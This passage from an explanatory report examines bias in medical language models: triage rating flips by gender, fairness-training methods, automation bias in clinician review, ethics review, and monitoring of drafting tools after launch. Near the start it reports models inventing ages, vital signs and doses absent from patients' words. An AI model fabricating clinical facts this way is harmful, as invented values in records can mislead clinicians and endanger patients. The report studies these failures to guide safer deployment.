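The invented details are a more serious problem. In 34% of the rewrites of patient voices, the model stated an age in numbers that the patient had not given, and half of these ages were off by at least eight years. The model also invented a vital sign, test result or dose in 29% of rewrites of the socioeconomic voice and 19% of rewrites of the cultural voice. The rate of invention ranged from 5% of rewrites for one Gemma model to 39% for a Mistral model. Rewrites also lost facts: they kept 96% of the facts in the clinical voice but only 84% and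 81% of those in the patient voices.

An invented blood pressure matters more in a medical record than in an exam because it could mislead the next doctor. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing rewrites to include only values that appear in the source. A clinic would also have to check that its model can do the task. The twelfth model, a medical version of Llama 3, usually failed to give a usable answer after rewriting, and its accuracy fell by 37.9 points.

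### Gender and emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026) tested simpler remedies in *EQUITRIAGE*, using records of real emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They made 9,346 pairs of records that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and had five models rate each record's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

The researchers repeated the test with a fairness instruction, with the patient's name, age and gender removed, and with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Each cell below gives the flip rate, then agreement with the hospital's triage ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

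| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Identity removed | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7%; 0.60 | 11.7%; 0.60 | 0.5%; 0.58 | 11.6%; 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0%; 0.54 | 11.3%; 0.51 | 11.9%; 0.45 | 57.5%; 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9%; 0.46 | 38.1%; 0.42 | 4.8%; 0.42 | 46.9%; 0.27 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7%; 0.50 | 34.3%; 0.43 | 13.5%; 0.46 | 46.9%; 0.37 |
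| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8%; 0.44 | 48.9%; 0.37 | 63.5%; 0.21 | 63.9%; −0.02 |

The many flips that remained after identity was removed are probably noise, because the two records in a pair should have been identical once the name, age and gender were gone and the pronouns were neutral. Gemini's 0.5% supports this, since it is close to the noise floor of 0.4% that Young and Matthews found when they reran 500 records through that model. They did not measure noise in the other four models. If Nemotron gives different answers to identical text 63.5% of the time, its 43.8% is very weak evidence that gender affects its answers.

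The direction of the flips is more informative. In DeepSeek's ratings with the ordinary prompt, the woman received the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. Combining that ratio with the flip rate gives a net disadvantage to women in about 4% of pairs. Removing identity brought the ratio to 1.00, while the fairness instruction left it at 2.12. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the ratio to 1.35 but made flips so common that the net disadvantage roughly doubled, to about 9% of pairs.

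The fairness instruction worked for Gemini, reducing the ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement. In GPT-4.1 Nano, it appears to have created a new bias. Flips were nearly balanced under the ordinary prompt, but with the instruction men fared worse in a net 4% of pairs.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement in all five models. Gemini gave 93% of patients the most urgent rating, and its flips were split equally between women and men. This is an extreme case of levelling down, because a triage tool that rates nearly everyone as most urgent can't identify who needs to be seen first. Young and Matthews suggest that listing risks one by one led the models to give more urgent ratings.

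Reasoning raised accuracy on the exam cases, and *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024) found that it reduced bias compared with ordinary prompts. The effect evidently depends on the task and the wording. EQUITRIAGE tested only one reasoning prompt and no models trained specifically to reason, so its result may not apply to newer models with that training.

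### What is lost when identity is removed

In EQUITRIAGE, removing patients' identifying details lowered agreement with the hospital's ratings in every model, slightly in Gemini and by half in Nemotron. One likely reason is that this also removed their ages. Chest pain is more worrying at 75 than at 25, so a tool should usually keep the patient's age even if it hides the name. Omar and colleagues give a similar warning about sex, which can change what a symptom means.

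The rewriting prompt told models to drop money worries, insurance and family pressures, but these social facts matter too. In the socioeconomic version of the dementia case, the shopkeeper says he delayed seeing a doctor because the fee wipes out a week's profit. Leaving this out does no harm when the model is identifying his disease, but it could harm him if the model then drafts a plan with three appointments he can't pay for. A clinic could withhold such details when the model rates urgency and supply them when it writes the plan.

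Removal is also incomplete, because other details hint at identity. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) looked for signals associated with race inside two small Google models, using hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which stated the patient's race. Given one Black and one White patient, a single signal correctly distinguished them 63% of the time in one model and 72% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine and prison.

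When the researchers artificially strengthened these signals, both models predicted much more often that a patient would become belligerent, but none of the written explanations mentioned race. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether race affected its answer.

Ahsan and Wallace also tried switching the signals off. When one model was asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, this reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%, while a prompt warning against stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But on realistic tasks using patient notes or pain cases, switching off the signals had almost no effect. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better, reducing the difference in four of five tests, though it overcorrected in the fifth.

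### Training on preferred answers

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, changed the models themselves. Their method starts with about 1,500 medical questions that don't mention the patient's identity, and treats each one as follows:

1. A "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, answers the question. This is the reference answer.
2. The teacher adds a randomly chosen race or gender to the question without changing its medical content.
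3. The model being trained answers the new question twice.
4. Software measures which answer is closer in meaning to the reference and marks it as preferred.
5. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the other one less so.

The last step uses the difference

(average log-probability per token of the preferred answer) − (average log-probability per token of the other answer)

and adjusts the model until this difference exceeds a set margin. Averaging per token stops an answer from winning simply because it is short.

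The researchers tested four small open models on pain treatment, referrals and scans, and triage. Differences between groups generally shrank after training. Before training, one medical model's probability of recommending a scan differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points in six of ten cases, and by 35 points in the worst case. Accuracy on 500 general biomedical questions did not fall much. The method also worked, slightly less well, when each model acted as its own teacher.

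Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred answer is not necessarily the fairer one, because software only checks which answer is closer to the reference. If the teacher's advice is poor, training could make the model's advice equally poor for everyone. For pain treatment and referrals, the study reports the gaps between groups but not whether each group's advice improved, so any narrowing could come from worse advice for some groups. The models studied are also old now.

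Training can narrow one accuracy gap and widen another. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) trained GPT-4o mini on difficult cases with varied patient identities. The accuracy gap between women and men narrowed from about 1.6 points to 1.0, but the gap between the best- and worst-served of five ethnic groups grew from about 6 points to 8. Before training, the model was 2.5 points more accurate for Black patients than for patients with no stated ethnicity. After training, it was 2.4 points less accurate for Black patients.

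Ordinary training to make a model more helpful may increase the differences. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small general model using a second model that scored its answers. The scoring model tended to rate an identical answer higher when the prompt described a White or male person. As training continued, answers became more helpful overall, but differences by race and gender grew.

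The researchers then trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They penalised differences in quality between the two answers, but only for questions where identity should not matter. Bias still grew, but more slowly, and the model kept most of its gain in helpfulness. It could also still adapt its answers when identity was relevant, which would not be possible if identity were deleted from the prompts.

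One variant, which pushed the model towards the same next word for both prompts, did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice fairness tests. But its longer answers still contained unnecessary remarks about race or gender. Demir and colleagues did not study medical tools specifically, but the same could happen with draft replies.

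## Do clinician review, ethical evaluation and monitoring catch unequal treatment?

These safeguards catch some unequal treatment. Clinicians correct some bad drafts but approve many other bad ones, and a clinician who checks one patient's draft at a time can't see differences between groups. An ethical evaluation can find problems before launch, but hospitals can often introduce a drafting tool without one. Monitoring reveals unequal treatment only if the hospital records results for each patient and compares them across groups.

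### Why do clinicians approve flawed drafts?

Laws often rely on a person to check AI output. California's AB 3030 requires no notice on messages that a licensed professional has reviewed. A Texas law in effect since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis only if they review every record it generates, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

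Biro and colleagues (2025) tested clinician review in a simulation, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 draft replies, four of which contained serious errors. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. A third misspelt a drug name, and the fourth gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines.

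At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts without any edits. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

Deferring to a machine's suggestion in this way is called automation bias. A doctor writing a reply from scratch has to work out what the patient needs, while one reviewing a finished draft only has to decide whether anything in it looks wrong, which makes a missing warning easy to overlook. Good drafts also make people less careful with the next one. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics that nobody who had just read 49 perfect notes would be fully attentive to the fiftieth. UCSF has no technical check that a doctor has read a note before signing it.

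The simulation was small, and Medical Economics describes no comparison group. Some of the doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft.

The review *For the record* cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces an obviously wrong word, whereas a language model can leave out a symptom and still produce a fluent note. The review says omissions may be especially hard to spot.

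It is hard to tell how carefully someone has checked a draft from how much they edited it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of an ambient scribe, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in the 960 notes with editing data and left 14.9% of those notes untouched. Most drafts may have needed little work, since 94.7% of a separate sample of 356 notes from the pilot had no significant errors. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. Editing also varied by specialty, so this range doesn't prove that some doctors were careless.

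### How do clinicians use draft replies?

Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, followed 75 staff at a New York health system for ten months. When staff saw an AI-drafted reply, they started from it in 19.4% of cases. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one.

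The 24 seconds saved can disappear if staff also read the drafts they don't use. The researchers estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. If a message took 20 seconds to read, a hypothetical figure, reading its draft would add 27 seconds. A nurse who read five drafts and used one would save 24 seconds on that reply but spend 108 seconds on the other four. The researchers couldn't tell whether staff read the unused drafts, but a nurse with a full inbox has a reason to skim drafts.

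Small corrections also take up time that staff could spend on medical content. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but frequent edits about scheduling took the most time in total.

At Dartmouth, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work drafts would save. They used data from 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians, and compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written. Their score combines two shares:

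score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers. If the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two sentences match, precision is 0.2, recall is 0.4 and the score is about 0.27. The researchers interpret this score as 27% less editing.

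The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, but one clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, scored only 0.24. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that a low score doesn't mean a draft is bad. The score also doesn't predict how much clinicians would edit in practice, because a busy doctor may send an acceptable draft that they would not have written. The hospital did not use the models on live messages.

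The biggest difference between the drafts and clinicians' replies was that the drafts asked fewer questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and about medication in 30%. Three small models without special instructions or training did so in 2% and 5%, respectively. Some of the clinicians' replies were written by paid experts who had guidance on what to include, so ordinary replies may contain fewer questions.

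Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. The doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

This weakness could contribute to inequity. In the Massachusetts portal study, patients from disadvantaged groups more often sent short messages, which may leave more for the clinic to ask about. If drafts rarely ask, these patients depend most on a reviewer to notice what is missing. The Dartmouth team did not test this, but they showed that models can improve. After training based on the kinds of content clinicians include, the small models asked about symptoms in 29% of replies and about medication in 20%.

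### Why can't a reviewer see a gap between groups?

Review affects a gap between groups through a simple product:

flawed replies sent = share of drafts with a flaw × share of flaws the reviewer misses

The table uses invented numbers, with a miss rate of 70% to match the poor results in the simulation.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
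| Flawed replies, if reviewers miss 70% of flaws in both groups | 3.5% | 7.0% | 3.5 |
| Flawed replies, if reviewers miss 70% in group A and 90% in group B | 3.5% | 9.0% | 5.5 |

If reviewers are equally careful with both groups, the absolute gap shrinks, but group B still gets twice as many flawed replies. If group B's drafts are harder to check, the gap is wider in the sent replies than in the drafts. This could happen if group B's drafts are in Spanish and most of the nurses read Spanish poorly.

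A model can treat groups unequally even when each of its drafts is reasonable on its own. Suppose it offers an appointment to 60% of patients with borderline symptoms in one group and 50% in another. A nurse could defend each draft, and would notice the pattern only by counting hundreds of them by group. In practice, clinicians correct individual records. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that they often changed names, doses and details of tests, or rearranged the text.

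Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply looks like. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 doctors at NYU rated replies without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They agreed on whether a reply was usable as a draft little more than chance would produce (0.012, where 0 is roughly chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A patient may therefore get a particular draft or not depending on which clinician opens the message.

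Human judgement reduced bias in the child-protection experiment, but doctors in the 2019 study of cost and need left most of the software's bias uncorrected. A hospital therefore has to measure how its reviewers affect bias before it can count them as a safeguard.

### Does a model's advice change a gap in doctors' decisions?

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to watch one of two videos of a patient with possible heart trouble. The patient spoke the same script in both videos, but was a White man in one and a Black woman in the other. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's risk and care. After each answer, they saw or asked for GPT-4's advice and could change their answer.

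| Correct answers | White man | Black woman | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 47% | 63% | 16 |
| After the advice | 65% | 80% | 15 |

The advice raised scores by about 18 points in both groups of physicians, so the gap between the groups barely changed. Deferring to the advice helped here because the advice was good. Initially, only 12% of the physicians answered the first question correctly, by choosing to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

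The initial gap favoured the Black woman, whereas an earlier study using the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that their participants may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. With 25 physicians per video and only one case, the trial could also have missed a modest change in the gap.

More importantly, the trial did not test biased advice. For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prewritten answer. For the other two, physicians questioned GPT-4 themselves, but the researchers had found in repeated tests that its suggestions did not vary with the patient's stated race or gender. The trial therefore shows that equally good advice for both patients can leave an existing gap in place. If a model gave one group worse advice, Biro's simulation suggests many doctors would accept it.

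### What can an ethics review stop?

In the US, an ethics committee for research is called an institutional review board. It must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The board asks whether the risks to participants are reasonable, whether participants are chosen fairly, and whether they have given proper consent. It can reject a study, require changes or stop one that has started.

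These powers cover research, but a hospital can introduce a drafting tool as a change to its own operations. NYU classed its pilot of draft replies as quality improvement, so the study by Small and colleagues did not go through a review board. This distinction is common and legitimate, but it means that the board, which has the clearest power to reject a tool, may never consider it. In the NYU study, GPT-4's drafts were harder to read than staff replies, a problem that a board might have asked about. The researchers considered this a significant concern for patients with low health or English literacy.

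An equity impact assessment covers the tool's effects on groups of patients, not only on study participants. The assessors might include clinicians, interpreters, technical staff and patients. They ask who will be affected, what care those people get now, who could end up worse off, and what the hospital will do about it. They can stop a launch only if the hospital gives them that authority.

Official guidance supports such assessments but seldom gives anyone a veto:

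- The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other data, recommends that governments require independent audits and impact assessments after large-scale release. It wants the results published and broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Governments can ignore this advice.
- The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It asks hospitals to set up a governance structure, assess risk and bias, and monitor tools in use. It is voluntary.
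- The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. They must identify who could be harmed, describe human oversight, and plan for complaints. They must send the results to a regulator but do not need its approval.

The EU duty covers emergency triage systems, but probably not a tool that only drafts routine replies. The EU AI Act originally set the duty to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027.

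### Should affected communities decide?

In KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026), the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that communities should help govern the AI tools meant to serve them, alongside regulators and review boards. One reason is that community members may notice problems that technical staff would probably miss. For example, a Somali interpreter may know that families share one phone, so a message about a pregnancy test could reach the wrong person. In the Google study of adversarial questions, equity experts and doctors reported different amounts of bias, so the choice of reviewers can affect which problems are found.

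The other reason is fairness. A drafting tool exposes patients to a new risk partly to save staff time, so patients should have some say over that risk.

Critics of consultation reply that it changes little if the hospital can ignore what people say. In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give citizens, and classed consultation without any assurance of influence as tokenism. A hospital could hold meetings with patients, launch the tool unchanged and still say it had involved the community.

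A panel of ten patient volunteers can't represent every group, and those with time for meetings may be better off than other patients. If the panel has the power to veto a tool, it could also reject one that would have helped, leaving people waiting longer for replies.

Giving the panel authority over specific decisions seems better than giving it a general veto or a general advisory role. The panel could set the largest gap between groups that the hospital may tolerate, see the results for each group and order a pause when a gap exceeds that limit. The hospital would also need to pay members and provide interpreters, or the panel would exclude many of the patients who most need to be represented on it.

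### A worked assessment of a drafting tool

A health system that wants a model to draft replies in English and Spanish could first run it silently for a month, generating drafts that staff can't see. NYU generated the drafts for the 2024 study during a similar silent phase. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing the tool in a separate copy of the inbox, which would also keep early mistakes away from patients.

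The findings below are invented.

| Question | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Who waits longest now? | Average wait is 18 hours in English and 30 in Spanish | Treat the 12-hour gap as the baseline |
| Do drafts omit needed warnings? | 4% do in English and 11% in Spanish | Keep the Spanish drafts hidden and fix them |
| Can staff check the drafts? | 3 of 20 nurses read Spanish well | Send any future Spanish drafts only to those three |
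| Can patients read them? | English drafts average tenth-grade level | Change the instructions and test again |
| Do reviewers catch errors? | Nurses miss 12 of 20 errors planted in test drafts | Add a list of warning signs next to each draft, then retest |

Launching in English alone could widen the gap, even though it seems cautious. If drafts cut the English wait from 18 hours to 12 and the Spanish wait stays at 30, the gap grows from 12 hours to 18. That is an amplification of 6 hours, even though nobody waits longer than before.

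The health system could use the time saved on English messages to have bilingual staff answer Spanish ones by hand. If the Spanish wait fell to 22 hours, the gap would be 10 hours, slightly narrower than at the start. The assessors should make moving staff to Spanish messages a condition of launch, since managers might otherwise use the saved time for something else.

### What should a hospital monitor after launch?

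A hospital should track results for all its patients, including those whose clinicians ignore the drafts. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarises a study in which using the drafts was associated with faster replies, but adopting the tool was associated with longer turnaround. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for easy messages. A hospital that measured only replies that used drafts could report a success while patients in general waited longer.

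Published evaluations often lack the data needed to compare groups. None of the six scribe evaluations that Ekstrom examined made this comparison. Five of the teams could not have made it afterwards because they had no data on individual patients, and the sixth had limited data. Ekstrom recommends that hospitals register an evaluation plan before rollout and include extra visits with interpreters or in other languages.

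Ekstrom also proposes checking scribes one stage at a time, first for word errors by language, accent and dialect, then for whether the software identified the right speaker, and then for omissions from the note. This would show where a difference between groups begins. If the transcripts are equally accurate for two groups but the notes are not, the difference arises after transcription, and better microphones won't correct it.

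Hospitals should also rerun a fixed set of test messages, because a model can change without anyone at the hospital deciding to change it. Goh and colleagues got consistent advice from ChatGPT until August 2023. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department.

#### Complaints

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they don't reliably show which group is worse off. If a tool harms 20 patients in group A and 40 in group B, and 10% of those harmed in group A complain but only 2% in group B do, the clinic will receive two complaints from group A and probably one or none from group B. Patients with limited English, or those who fear losing their doctor, may be less likely to complain. Patients also don't know what the clinic wrote to anyone else, so they can't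 complain about unequal treatment that only a comparison would reveal.

#### When to switch a tool off

A hospital should decide before launch what result will make it pause the tool. If it tests ten groups every month at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about six false alarms a year even if the tool treats everyone equally, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. One solution is to set two thresholds, so that a small gap between groups prompts a closer look and a large gap that lasts two months prompts a pause. The hospital should also pause the tool immediately after a single dangerous error, such as a draft that tells someone with stroke symptoms to rest.

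Pausing a tool becomes harder as staff come to depend on it. Wachter told Medical Economics that about 70% of UCSF's physicians use a scribe, and that the hospital might lose "a fair number of doctors" if it switched the scribes off. Managers who face that risk have a strong reason to explain away a bad result, so it is better to give the power to pause a tool to someone who isn't responsible for its success.

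#### Missing demographic data

Results by group are only as accurate as the records of who belongs to each group. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 Somali-speaking patients but has recorded the preferred language of only 700. It answers 90% of messages from those 700 on time, because the software sends them to an interpreter, but only 60% of messages from the other 300. The true rate for Somali speakers is 81%, but the monitoring report shows 90%, the same as for English speakers.

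Guessing a patient's group from their name would introduce new errors. The hospital should instead ask patients, explain why it wants to know and let them decline. It should also report patients with missing data as a separate group. In this example, the hospital could see from the 60% on-time rate in the "unknown" row that something was wrong.

#### Small hospitals

Monitoring requires analysts, time and enough patients in each group. Ekstrom describes even the most immediate research priorities as feasible for organisations "with evaluation capacity", which many small hospitals lack. If only large hospitals monitor their tools, patients elsewhere will be the last to benefit from the findings. Ekstrom suggests that vendors publish results by group as a routine condition of deployment, which would shift some of the cost to them.

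A cheaper check is to have a bilingual clinician read 30 randomly chosen replies to one group each month. If one reply in ten has a serious flaw, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one flawed reply. If one in a hundred does, the chance is only 26%, so a small hospital would need to pool data with other hospitals to find rarer problems.
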